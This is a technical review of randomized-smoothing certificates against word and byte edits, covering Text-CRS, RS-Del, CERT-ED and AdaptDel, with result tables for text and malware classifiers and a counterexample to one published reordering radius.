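The order limit therefore allows any one word to be deleted from an average news item. The two-word threshold applies only to texts that fill the available places.

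### Inserting an arbitrary word

The calculation for insertion is similar. In a text that fills all n places, a new word at the front moves n − 1 places from the last row and each remaining word moves back by one, for a total displacement of 2(n − 1). In a padded text of m words, the new word replaces the first blank instead, so the displacement is 2m. For an average news item this is 86 places, again within the limit at a score of 0.99.

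Insertion also has to satisfy a limit on the distance between embeddings, and padding does not remove this obstacle. The attacker may insert any word in the vocabulary, so a guarantee for arbitrary insertions must allow for the largest distance between any two embeddings, which Huang and colleagues call D*. Because the distances combine as the square root of a sum of squares, r insertions can change the embedding matrix by as much as

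√r · D*.

The radii reported for Text-CRS are smaller than D*, so the certificate does not cover even one arbitrary insertion, whatever the length of the text. It covers some insertions, but an attacker who can choose any words can avoid them.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues state the objection more cautiously, writing that certificates of this type "typically fail to cover edit distance perturbations of any magnitude". The word "typically" allows for exceptions such as the padded texts in the table.

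### What a full shuffle guarantees

If the words are fully shuffled, it doesn't matter how far an attacker moves them. A text and any rearrangement of it produce the same distribution of shuffled copies, so the smoothed classifier gives both the same label.

Zhang and colleagues rely on this in proving Theorem 4, but their radius for reordering does not use it. For a text with 256 places, their formula certifies a displacement of at most 256, while a full shuffle protects against every reordering, including a complete reversal, which has a displacement of 32,768. They also report that certified accuracy falls as the radius grows and then drops abruptly to zero. For reordering under a full shuffle, the true certified accuracy is the same at every radius, because any prediction stable under one reordering is stable under all of them.

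A defence against reordering alone does not need random copies. A classifier that first sorts the words alphabetically also gives the same answer for every rearrangement, and this guarantee is exact. The random shuffle is useful in Text-CRS because it can be combined with noise that protects against changes to the words themselves.

With displacement no longer a factor, only the number of deletions matters. The previous section's bound for blanked words then covers deletions at any position, up to five in the example there.

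The bound for deletions applies only to texts that fit within the classifier's input limit. If a review has 300 words and the classifier reads the first 256, deleting one of those 256 moves the 257th word into the input. The edit then changes a word instead of blanking one, which the bound doesn't cover.

A different bound covers this case too, although neither *Text-CRS* nor *CERT-ED* derives it. Because a full shuffle ignores order, the classifier depends only on which words occupy the n places and how often each occurs. An insertion, deletion or substitution changes at most one of these n entries:

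- A substitution replaces one word with another.
- An insertion replaces a blank, or the word that it pushes out.
- A deletion replaces the word with a blank, or with the word that comes into view.

Let p be the probability that the deletion method of Text-CRS blanks each word. After r edits, all the changed entries are blank in both versions with probability at least p^r. Using the same shuffle and the same coin tosses for both texts then gives identical copies. The winning class therefore keeps a score of at least

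μ − 1 + p^r.

This is the Levenshtein bound from *RS-Del*, with the blanking probability in place of the deletion rate. At p = 0.7, the highest level in the Text-CRS experiments, a score above 0.8 guarantees that the prediction will not change under one edit of any kind at any position, combined with any reordering. Two edits would require a higher blanking probability, since 0.7² is below one half. So the deletion classifier of Text-CRS can have a small edit-distance certificate of its own, which holds for texts of any length.

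A classifier that fully shuffles its input must give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same label, because they contain the same words. It must also give the same label to a film review that calls the acting "good, not bad" and one that calls it "bad, not good", so a sentiment classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. Shuffling reduced accuracy only slightly on the tasks tested, but it matters more when the label depends on who did what to whom, or on which word "not" applies to.

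### Shuffling within groups

The reply covers all the insertion and deletion experiments in *Text-CRS*, because they always shuffle the whole text. Its reordering experiments also use groups of 64 and 128 words, and these settings depend on the published radius. A small example shows that this radius can be wrong. The calculation is not in any of the papers.

Suppose we shuffle the eight-word message "claim your free prize online before midnight today" in groups of four. Swapping "prize" and "online" moves each word one place, so the total displacement is 2. If λ is the group length, the radius is 4(p_A − p_B), so a lead p_A − p_B of 0.5 gives a radius of 2, which should be enough to cover the swap.

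Suppose first that the groups are fixed blocks, with places 1 to 4 in one and places 5 to 8 in the other. "Prize" is then always in the first half of a copy of the original and in the second half of a copy of the edited message, so the two messages never produce the same copy. A base classifier that checks which half contains "prize" would give a different output on every copy after the edit, so even a perfect score offers no protection against this swap.

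*Text-CRS* describes groups chosen at random, which makes the two sets of copies overlap. If "prize" and "online" are in the same group, the shuffle mixes them, so swapping them beforehand makes no difference. But each word shares its group with only three of the seven others, so the two words are in different groups with probability 4/7.

A contrived base classifier can exploit this by tracing a path through each copy. The path starts at the original position of "prize". It then moves to the original position of whichever word is now there, and repeats this step until it returns to the start. The classifier labels the copy as legitimate if the path passes through the original position of "online", and as spam otherwise.

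Words move only within their groups, so the path stays within one group. If "prize" and "online" share a group, the path from one home reaches the other in exactly half of the shuffles. The original message therefore scores 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14 for "legitimate" and 11/14, or about 0.79, for "spam". The lead is 4/7 and the published radius is 2.29, so the swap should be safe.

Any shuffle, applied to both the original and the edited message, produces copies that differ only in having "prize" and "online" exchanged. Exchanging two words joins their paths if they were separate and splits the path if they shared one, so the base classifier's answer changes for every shuffle. The spam score falls from 11/14 to 3/14, and the smoothed classifier labels the edited message legitimate.

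If λ is half the group length, the radius in this example is 1.14, which does not cover the swap. But the same construction is a counterexample to both versions of the formula at the sizes used in the experiments. The table assumes a text of 256 different words and a swap of two neighbouring words, which again has a displacement of 2.

| Group length | Winner's score before the swap | Same class after the swap | Radius if λ is the group length | Radius if λ is half of it |
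|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 48 | 24 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 64 | 32 |

The proof in Appendix A.2 of *Text-CRS* does not rule out this example, because it assumes independent noise for each word. Under that assumption, with λ = 4, swapping two neighbouring words can change a class's score by at most 1/4. With random groups, the score in the eight-word example changes by 4/7. In a real shuffle, a word that takes another's place shows that the two places belong to the same group, and the base classifier can combine such information from the whole copy.

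A trained network is unlikely to follow paths between homes, so the example does not show that real predictions change after a swap. But a certificate has to hold for every base classifier, and this certificate does not, so the Text-CRS reordering radii are not proven guarantees for groups smaller than the whole text.

The proof would be valid for a slightly different shuffle, one that adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to each word's position, as the appendix assumes, and then sorts the words by the results. The sorting can count as part of the base classifier, so the proof applies and the radius is λ(p_A − p_B). If λ is small, words stay roughly where they were, so the classifier still has some information about order, unlike with a full shuffle. The scores would have to be measured again, because the published ones come from a different shuffle.

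### Moved words under random deletion

The Levenshtein distance counts a moved word as two edits, but Theorem 5 of *RS-Del* gives a better bound. A move leaves the length of the text unchanged and shortens the longest common subsequence by at most one word, however far the word travels. After k moves, the winning class therefore has a score of at least

μ − 1 + p_del^k,

which is the bound for k substitutions.

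With a deletion rate of 90% and a score of 0.99, the Levenshtein radius is 6. Moving a word takes at most two edits, so this radius guarantees that the prediction will not change under any three moves. Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to any six moves. Huang and colleagues do not state a certificate for moved words, but one follows directly from their theorem and needs no further sampling.

A move enters the bound in the same way as a substitution, so both can count towards the same limit. In this example, the guarantee covers any combination of up to six insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves. Swapping two neighbouring words counts as one move rather than two substitutions. Swapping two distant words counts as two edits, whether they are treated as moves or substitutions.

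Moving a block of words counts as one move for each word in the block or each word it passes, whichever is fewer. Moving a 20-word sentence past a three-word one counts as three moves. For a file with a deletion rate of 99.5% and a score of 0.99, the Levenshtein radius is 134 bytes. That guarantee covers up to 67 moved bytes if each counts as two edits, or 134 if each counts as one.

The same bound applies to AdaptDel, apart from a small rounding difference, because a move does not change the text's length and so does not change the deletion rate. In the earlier example of a 1,000-word text with a deletion rate of 98%, a score of 0.99 guarantees that the prediction stays the same after any 33 moves.

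**Short moves cost less.** Theorem 5 treats a move of one place like a move across the whole text. The earlier calculation for "today", which moved past four words, gives a better bound for short moves. If a word moves past d others, the probability that the copies differ is at most

(1 − p_del)(1 − p_del^d).

At a deletion rate of 90%, a swap of neighbouring words affects the remaining text only if both words survive, which has a 1% chance. As d, the distance a word moves, grows, the chance that the move affects the remaining text approaches 10%, the amount Theorem 5 allows for each move. The table shows how many moves this argument can certify at a score of 0.99 if they are in separate parts of the text. The displacement column gives the measure that Text-CRS would use.

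| Words passed | Displacement of each move | Largest change in score from one move | Moves certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.010 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.041 | 16 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.088 | 7 |
| any number | any | 0.100 | 6 |

The certificates for random deletion can thus also reflect how far words move, although the published radii do not account for this distance. A full shuffle protects against far more reordering. Reversing a text of 200 different words counts as 199 moves under Theorem 5, because the original and reversed texts have a longest common subsequence of one word. The theorem can certify at most six moves here.

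Random deletion can distinguish a text from its reversal, which a full shuffle cannot. But it is almost as insensitive to small changes of order. Suppose a 200-word film review contains the phrase "good, not bad" and the attacker changes it to "bad, not good". After deletion, the two versions can differ only if at least two of these three words survive. At a deletion rate of 90% this happens 2.8% of the time, so the score for "positive" can change by at most 0.028. Unless the vote was that close, the smoothed classifier gives both reviews the same label.

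## Measured guarantees on text

In published experiments, random deletion protects the median e-mail or news article against three to ten word edits, and the median review against three at most. These figures are for deletion rates that preserve most of the classifier's accuracy. The base classifier in every experiment is RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on randomly shortened texts.

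### Certified accuracy on short news items

The most recent measurements date from November 2026. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied the CERT-ED certificate to AG News, whose items average 38 words and fall into four topics. The table gives certified accuracy for that certificate and for their check on a single random copy, which needs less computation but covers only insertions.

| Edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
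|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance certificate | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |
| Single-copy check | 92.0% | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

The certificate covers more than half of the items only up to three edits. The check that needs less computation loses about a fifth of the certified items at one edit and three fifths at three. It also wrongly approves up to 4.5% of items, depending on the number of edits.

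### What AdaptDel adds to a fixed rate

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues used four collections of longer texts. Yelp contains customer reviews with five levels of sentiment, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. SpamAssassin contains e-mails for spam detection, and LUN contains news articles for detecting unreliable news. The fixed-rate method, CERT-ED, deleted 90% of the words, and AdaptDel used 90% as its minimum rate. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by the mean certified radius in words. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero.

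| Collection (average words) | No smoothing | Fixed 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (134) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 50% in mean radius is an average over datasets with very different results. Compared with the fixed deletion rate, AdaptDel increased the mean radius by 14% to 32%, or 23% on average. AdaptDel+ more than doubled the mean radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, but added only 18% on IMDB and 3% on Yelp.

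AdaptDel lost 0 to 2 points of accuracy compared with earlier certified methods, as Huang and colleagues report, but AdaptDel+ lost more than they report, with drops of 2.4 points on Yelp and 3.1 on LUN. Compared with an unsmoothed classifier, all three deletion methods lost 11 to 13 points on Yelp and about 5 on IMDB. On Yelp, none of the three could certify robustness to even one edit for the median review.

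AdaptDel's gains come mainly from long texts, because it raises the deletion rate only for texts longer than average. On Yelp and IMDB, it improved most clearly on the longest quarter of the reviews, and results were mixed on the rest. AdaptDel+ gave stronger guarantees at every length on SpamAssassin, but did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of LUN. Huang and colleagues suspect that its search for the number of surviving words was unstable there.

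### Thirty orders of magnitude, counted in edits

*AdaptDel* also reports that the median certified cardinality grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Certified cardinality is the number of different texts that a certificate covers. It can be used to compare certificates that use different distances, such as Levenshtein and Hamming.

With the vocabulary of about 50,000 words that Huang and colleagues assume, each edit added to the radius at these radii multiplies the number by a few million, or six or seven orders of magnitude. A gain of 30 orders of magnitude therefore corresponds to four or five more edits.

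AdaptDel+ produced the largest gains. On SpamAssassin the median rose from 10^38.7 to 10^72.7, equivalent to about five more edits, and on LUN it rose from 10^37.7 to 10^66.9, equivalent to between four and five more. The mean radius rose by more, 7.3 edits on SpamAssassin and 5.8 on LUN, which suggests that some texts gained far more than the median text.

The count also depends on the assumed vocabulary size. With 500,000 words, each edit would add one more order of magnitude to the count without strengthening the guarantee. Most of the texts counted are nonsense that no attacker would send, because the new words can be any words.

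### How much a higher fixed rate would achieve

AdaptDel+ can delete far more than 90% of the words, so comparing it with a fixed rate of 90% is not quite fair. Huang and colleagues had already tested a fixed rate of 95% in *CERT-ED*. The next table shows those results beside the AdaptDel ones. Each cell gives accuracy, then the base-10 logarithm of the median certified cardinality.

| Method | SpamAssassin | LUN | IMDB |
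|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 90% | 97.8%, 38.7 | 98.2%, 37.7 | 88.3%, 14.5 |
| Fixed 95% | 97.8%, 67.0 | 96.1%, 61.4 | 85.6%, 21.2 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 95% | 97.7%, 69.8 | 96.2%, 65.7 | 85.3%, 20.9 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9%, 72.7 | 95.1%, 66.9 | 88.1%, 14.0 |

Raising the fixed deletion rate to 95% gives about four fifths of AdaptDel+'s gain on SpamAssassin and LUN, with higher accuracy on both. AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 95% adds less than one edit to the median on these two collections and nothing on IMDB.

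However, the median understates AdaptDel's benefit for long texts. At a minimum of 90%, the median cardinality on SpamAssassin was almost the same as with the fixed rate, but the mean radius was 24% higher. The means can't be compared at 95% because *CERT-ED* reports only medians.

### Deletion compared with masking

*CERT-ED*, the earlier study, from 2024, mainly compares its method with the masking method RanMASK. Huang and colleagues used the same RoBERTa model, training procedure and number of random copies for both methods. They tested both on five collections, including SatNews, which contains articles for detecting satirical news. The table gives accuracy and median certified radius when each method removes 90% of the words.

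| Collection (average words) | No smoothing | Deletion | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38) | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 | 92.4%, 4 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.7%, 6 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 86.9%, 2 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 97.9%, 6 |
| SatNews (385) | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 4 |

Masking certifies against substitutions only, so deletion gives a broader guarantee at the same radius. On the four collections of longer texts, it does so with slightly higher accuracy. On SatNews, deletion's certified set is up to 10^10 times as large as masking's at the same accuracy, which is a difference of one or two edits.

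On IMDB, masking was less accurate than deletion on long reviews but slightly more accurate on short ones. In the shortest quarter of reviews, averaging 92 words, masking reached 89.6% and deletion 88.9%. In the longest quarter, averaging 461 words, masking fell to 81.9% and deletion to 87.3%.

A masked copy of a 461-word review contains about 415 blanks and 46 words. Deletion leaves only the 46 words, which look more like the ordinary text RoBERTa was pretrained on. Huang and colleagues suggest that large numbers of blanks make the model less accurate. RoBERTa's input limit of 512 tokens may also contribute, because a masked copy of a very long review can exceed it and have its end cut off. At a 95% masking rate, RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while deletion at the same rate reached 85.6%.

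The blanks left by masking help in short texts because they preserve the text's length and the positions of the surviving words, which deletion discards. In the shortest quarter of AG News, where texts average 27 words, masking was 1.5 points more accurate than deletion, and its median certificate covered about one more edit.

### Why reviews and short texts certify poorly

The next table shows how the deletion rate affects accuracy and median radius in *CERT-ED*. The last row gives the ceiling from the proof.

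| Collection | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |
| Ceiling | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

IMDB and SpamAssassin texts have almost the same average length, so the difference in their median radii comes from the task. At a deletion rate of 95%, both keep about 11 words on average. The median radius is 10 on SpamAssassin, which corresponds to a lower confidence bound on the score of at least 0.90, and 3 on IMDB, which corresponds to a bound between 0.64 and 0.69.

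A film review's sentiment can depend on one adjective or on the word "not", and random deletion removes that word from most copies. The remaining words may suggest either sentiment, so the votes split. By contrast, signs of spam appear throughout a message. Even at a deletion rate of 99%, which leaves only two or three words of an average e-mail, the classifier labels 84% of the e-mails correctly and certifies the median one against 25 edits.

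Yelp is also harder because it has five classes. A review that loses most of its words may still be clearly positive, but not how positive, and many of the votes then go to the neighbouring class. In the AdaptDel experiments, raising the minimum rate from 50% to 95% increased the mean radius on Yelp from 0.16 to only 1.41, while accuracy fell from 67.9% to 48.4%.

On AG News, the main problem is the shortage of words. At a deletion rate of 95%, an average item keeps about two words, and 14% of its copies are empty. Raising the rate from 90% to 95% lowered accuracy by 4 points and left the median radius at 3. At 99%, more than two thirds of the copies are empty, so the smoothed classifier assigns virtually every item the same topic and its accuracy is 25%, which is chance level for four topics.

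Three edits are 8% of an average AG News item but only 1.3% of an average IMDB review, and ten edits are about 4% of an average SpamAssassin e-mail. Relative to length, the guarantees are strongest for the news items.

Deletion does not always reduce accuracy. On SatNews, the smoothed classifier with an 80% deletion rate reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for the unsmoothed one. Huang and colleagues describe this as surprising but do not explain it.

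### Computing time

Huang and colleagues found that certification on an A100 graphics processor took 3.3 seconds per IMDB review with deletion and 13.3 seconds with masking. At those rates, certifying all 25,000 reviews in the test set would take about 23 hours with deletion and 93 hours with masking.

Deletion is faster because its copies are shorter. A masked copy is as long as the original text, while a copy with 90% deletion has a tenth of the words. RoBERTa's computation grows with the number of tokens, and the part that compares tokens with one another grows with the square of that number. The advantage was smaller on the short AG News items, where deletion took 2.4 seconds and masking took 4.0.

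Training benefits too. One pass through the IMDB training set took 128 seconds with deletion, 258 without smoothing and 341 with masking.

AdaptDel+ reduced certification time further, to 1.8 seconds per IMDB review and 1.9 per SpamAssassin e-mail. Huang and colleagues found AdaptDel itself 20% faster than the fixed rate in a standardised test on SpamAssassin, but their table of full certification times lists 4.1 seconds for AdaptDel and 3.3 for the fixed rate on the same collection. AdaptDel's training passes were the shortest of all, but it needed more of them. On Yelp, it took about 43 hours to complete 155 passes, while the fixed rate took 39 hours to complete 60.

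### No results yet with larger language models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a random-deletion certificate with a larger language model as the base classifier. Zargarbashi and colleagues' text experiment used RoBERTa-base. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths large language models, but it masks random words and replaces them with similar ones instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o-based detector is also certified only against substitutions.

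A larger model could help most with reviews, where the scores are far below 1. On SpamAssassin and LUN, the median text already reaches the ceiling at rates of 80% and 90%, so a better model would have to work at higher rates to certify more edits. A larger model would also need to process thousands of copies of each text, although they would be short.

### Text-CRS results for each operation

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS with LSTM and BERT base classifiers on 500 test texts each from AG News, IMDB and a collection of positive and negative Amazon product reviews. The table gives certified accuracy with BERT at the lowest and highest noise levels.

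| Collection | No smoothing | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8%, 91.2% | 95.6%, 94.4% | 93.6%, 91.2% | 94.6%, 92.8% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 93.6%, 87.6% | 94.8%, 93.8% | 94.4%, 89.0% | 93.8%, 88.6% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6%, 78.8% | 92.2%, 91.8% | 90.8%, 84.0% | 91.4%, 89.2% |

A text counts as certified in these percentages however small its radius. Over both models, all three collections and all four operations, the best of the three noise levels averaged 90.2%, compared with 91.2% for unsmoothed classifiers. With only 500 texts, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so small differences between them mean little.

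More noise usually lowers accuracy but permits a larger radius. If the model assigns all 100,000 sampled copies to the winning class, the published formula for substitution gives a total synonym rank of 88 at the lowest noise level and 444 at the highest. For insertion with BERT, the largest embedding distance rises from 1.9 to 5.7. Strong insertion noise harms the LSTM more than BERT, reducing the LSTM's certified accuracy on IMDB from 82.2% to 71.4%.

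Reordering is an exception. Its highest noise level is a full shuffle, so the 94.4%, 93.8% and 91.8% in the table hold for any change of word order.

Deletion is another exception. For texts of average length in these collections, the blanking probability affects the published radius only through the vote scores, so a higher probability can increase the radius only if it also improves those scores.

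Zhang and colleagues compared Text-CRS with two earlier certificates, SAFER and CISS, on substitution attacks. Text-CRS was more accurate in all but two settings in their table, although they state that it was more accurate in every one. SAFER scored 82.8% against 82.6% for Text-CRS on Amazon with the LSTM at low noise, and CISS scored 84.0% against 78.8% for Text-CRS on IMDB with BERT at high noise.

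Certified accuracy also rose with the number of sampled copies, more on IMDB than on AG News. This may be because more IMDB reviews have scores close to one half, where a slightly tighter bound can determine whether the procedure certifies them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of possible copies of a long text, which is less likely because the width of the confidence interval depends only on the score and the number of copies sampled.

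### What the 81.7% and the 64% measure

The abstract of *Text-CRS* reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% and a 64% improvement over earlier methods. Both figures come from a test on texts that five published attacks had altered. Zhang and colleagues kept only the altered texts that fooled an unsmoothed classifier, so that classifier's accuracy on them is 0%. They then counted how many of these texts Text-CRS labelled correctly and certified.

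| Attack | Text-CRS, certified | SAFER, certified | SAFER, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (substitution) | 88.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| WordReorder | 86.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| SynonymInsert | 79.3% | 0% | 71.8% |
| BAE-Insert | 77.1% | 0% | 75.7% |
| InputReduction (deletion) | 77.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| Average | 81.7% | 17.3% | 76.2% |

The improvement is 64 percentage points, the difference between 81.7% and 17.3%. Most of it arises because SAFER has no certificate for reordering, insertion or deletion, so it scores zero on four of the five attacks even though it labels most of the altered texts correctly. On substitution, which both methods certify, the difference is 1.5 points. Text-CRS's certified accuracy differs by 5.5 points from the share of texts that SAFER labels correctly.

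The certificates are for the altered texts and guarantee that small further changes would not affect the label, so the 81.7% average is also not the share of attacks that a certificate for the original text would have ruled out. That average comes from choosing the classifier to suit each attack. The general insertion method, which does not require knowing the attack in advance, averaged 78.1%.

### Why these figures do not rank the methods

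On IMDB, the Text-CRS deletion method has a certified accuracy of 89.2% at its highest noise level. This includes correctly classified reviews with any positive radius, and for a review of average length the published formula allows at most one deletion. CERT-ED has an accuracy of 88.3% at a deletion rate of 90%, but this is ordinary accuracy, which doesn't require a certificate. The median certificate for that classifier covers any two edits. The studies also used different base classifiers, test texts and error levels.

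The two kinds of radius would cover different attacks even with identical models and texts. The Text-CRS substitution radius can cover replacing 30 words with their closest synonyms, which is far outside a Levenshtein radius of 2. That Levenshtein radius covers inserting one unrelated word at the start of a review, but the Text-CRS insertion certificate may not.

The number of texts a certificate covers, its certified cardinality, is also not enough to compare the two defences. A full shuffle protects a 43-word news item against every reordering, which is more than 10^52 texts if no word repeats. The median CERT-ED certificate on AG News at a 90% deletion rate covers about 10^19. The shuffle covers more texts, but none of them contains a word that was not in the original.

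## Measured guarantees on executable files

Program files can lose a far larger share of their tokens than texts can and still be classified accurately. In the malware experiments of Huang and colleagues, a detector that receives only one byte in 200 still labels 96.5% of files correctly, and the median certificate covers any 137 byte edits. On text, the largest median certificate at similar accuracy covered ten word edits. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of the median file, so the guarantee for files covers more edits than the one for text but a much smaller share of the input.

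### Why edit distance suits program files

Certificates for images measure how far pixel values move, because a slightly brighter pixel is a small change. Byte values have no such scale. In program code, the byte 144 is an instruction that does nothing, while 145 swaps the contents of two registers. Elsewhere in the same file, either value might be part of an address or a picture. Counting how many bytes change therefore makes more sense than measuring how far their values move.

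Files also vary in length, and the Windows program format lets an attacker add bytes as well as overwrite them. An attacker can overwrite most of the header kept for compatibility with DOS, because it is unused, and can append bytes after the last section of the file, because Windows ignores them. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, measures the size of attacks by Levenshtein distance because it counts both added and overwritten bytes.

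Huang and colleagues also argue that reaching a larger edit distance takes an attacker more work. Many attacks make a small edit, query the detector and repeat, so the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This argument is weaker for attacks that paste in a large block at once.

### The detector and the two collections

The base classifier is MalConv, a convolutional neural network that reads raw bytes. It turns each byte into a vector of eight numbers and scans the file in windows of 500 bytes. MalConv processes only the first 2 MB of a file, but this does not weaken the certificate. An inserted byte may push another past the limit, and the bound for a pair of sequences treats the insertion and the lost byte together like a single substitution.

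The malicious files in Sleipnir2 come from VirusShare, a public malware repository. Huang and colleagues took the benign ones from a Windows 7 virtual machine with over 300 software packages installed. VTFeed consists of files that users submitted to VirusTotal, a scanning service, during two weeks in 2020. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. VTFeed leaves out files flagged by 1 to 39 products, which probably makes it easier to classify than a live feed. The test sets contain 13,904 and 27,832 files, about half of them malicious.

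Antivirus software needs to keep false alarms rare, so Huang and colleagues adjusted MalConv's cut-off until each detector flagged 0.5% of the benign test files. Because they set the cut-off on the test files, the results may be slightly optimistic.

| Collection | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius (bytes) | Median share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
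| | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.002% |
| | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 0.005% |
| | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 0.009% |
| | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.026% |
| | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.056% |
| | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 0.005% |
| | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 0.012% |

On Sleipnir2, accuracy barely changes as the deletion rate rises to 99%. At 99.5%, the smoothed detector correctly labels 91% of the test files and certifies them to a radius of at least 128 bytes.

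Because the cut-off fixes the false-alarm rate, nearly all the lost accuracy is missed malware. On Sleipnir2, the unsmoothed detector misses 1.8% of the malicious files, and the smoothed detector with a 99.5% deletion rate misses 6.8%. A 2.4-point drop in accuracy therefore means almost four times as much undetected malware. On VTFeed, an accuracy of 86.9% implies that the detector misses, or abstains on, about a quarter of the malicious files.

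The median VTFeed file is about half a megabyte, so even a copy with 99% of its bytes deleted keeps around 5,000 bytes. Sleipnir2 may be easier to classify because its benign files come from one machine and its malware from elsewhere, and the two sources may differ in ways unrelated to whether a file is malicious. Both classes in VTFeed come from a single feed, so it is probably the better guide to performance in practice.

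### Why the median stops at 137 bytes

At 99.5% deletion, the median certified radius is 137 bytes, the largest possible with 4,000 sampled copies per file. Certifying 138 bytes requires a score of at least 0.99929, but even if all 4,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on the score is only 0.99925. About 4,230 copies with the same label would be enough, but no number of copies would certify 139 bytes. For the median file to reach 137 bytes, at least 3,994 of its 4,000 copies must have received the same label.

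A near-unanimous vote can still be wrong. At 99.9% deletion, the median radius is also close to its maximum possible value, but the detector misses or abstains on between a quarter and a third of the malware. Some of the missed files are presumably certified as "benign" with a large radius.

### How half a percent of a file can be enough

A radius of 137 bytes is 0.0555% of the file, which implies a median file of roughly 247,000 bytes, so each copy keeps about 1,235 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the high accuracy. One is that the 1,000 copies used to choose the class together include almost the whole file, even at a deletion rate of 99.9%. But at that rate each byte has only a 63% chance of appearing in at least one copy, compared with 99.3% when the deletion rate is 99.5%. Coverage also explains little because MalConv classifies each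 copy separately, so a near-unanimous vote requires almost every copy to contain enough evidence on its own.

Their other explanation, that some signals survive deletion, is more convincing. These signals include how often each byte value occurs and how long the file is. If 30% of a file's bytes are zeros, a sample of 1,235 bytes usually gives that share to within about 1.3 percentage points. The length of the copy also gives the size of the file to within about 3%. Instruction sequences do not survive, since only about six of the roughly 247,000 pairs of neighbouring bytes in the median file remain intact in a copy. The smoothed detector must therefore rely on overall statistics and on evidence that recurs throughout the file.

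At 99.9% deletion, the median file's copies have about 247 bytes, half of one MalConv window. Huang and colleagues always kept at least 500 bytes during training, so the training data included no copies this short. This may have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

Short texts have too few tokens for such high deletion rates. At 99.5% deletion, 83% of the copies of a 38-word news item would be empty, and a 231-word film review would keep about one word. But files and texts face the same trade-off. The number of edits that can be certified is at most about 0.69 divided by the share of tokens kept, so if the classifier needs k surviving tokens per copy, certified edits can make up at most about 0.69/k of the input.

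| Input | Deletion rate | Tokens kept per copy | Ceiling on edits | Ceiling as share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item, 38 words | 90% | 4 | 6 | 16% |
| E-mail, 228 words | 95% | 11 | 13 | 6% |
| Program file, 247,000 bytes | 99.5% | 1,235 | 138 | 0.06% |

A single word usually carries much more information about the class than a byte does. The text classifiers therefore need only a few tokens, and their guarantees cover a larger share of the input.

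A fixed deletion rate also suits some files better than others. At 99.5%, each copy of a 1,500-byte program keeps about 8 bytes, while each copy of a 2 MB program keeps 10,000. Across the test set, the radius ranges from 0% to 9% of the file. AdaptDel's rule could keep about 1,235 bytes from the 2 MB program and raise that program's ceiling to around 1,120 edits, but Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel only on text. Their certification algorithm checks every mix of edits at each radius. Checking up to 1,120 edits would take more than 230 million calculations per file, so the algorithm would need a shortcut.

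### What 128 bytes can change

Antivirus companies widely use YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns written by malware analysts. Huang and colleagues ran one industrial rule set on a sample of VTFeed files and found that 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could therefore avoid most of these matches by changing fewer than 128 bytes, and often far fewer, since altering one byte of a pattern may be enough.

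This comparison shows that small edits matter in malware detection, but it does not measure how many edits it takes to fool a neural network. It also combines YARA matches from one collection, VTFeed, where no tested setting can certify more than 68 bytes, with the 128-byte guarantee from another, Sleipnir2.

Two published attacks on neural detectors alter file headers and change a median of 17 and 58 bytes respectively, both within the Sleipnir2 radius. Three others change between 17 kilobytes and 2 megabytes.

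### Files that would not run

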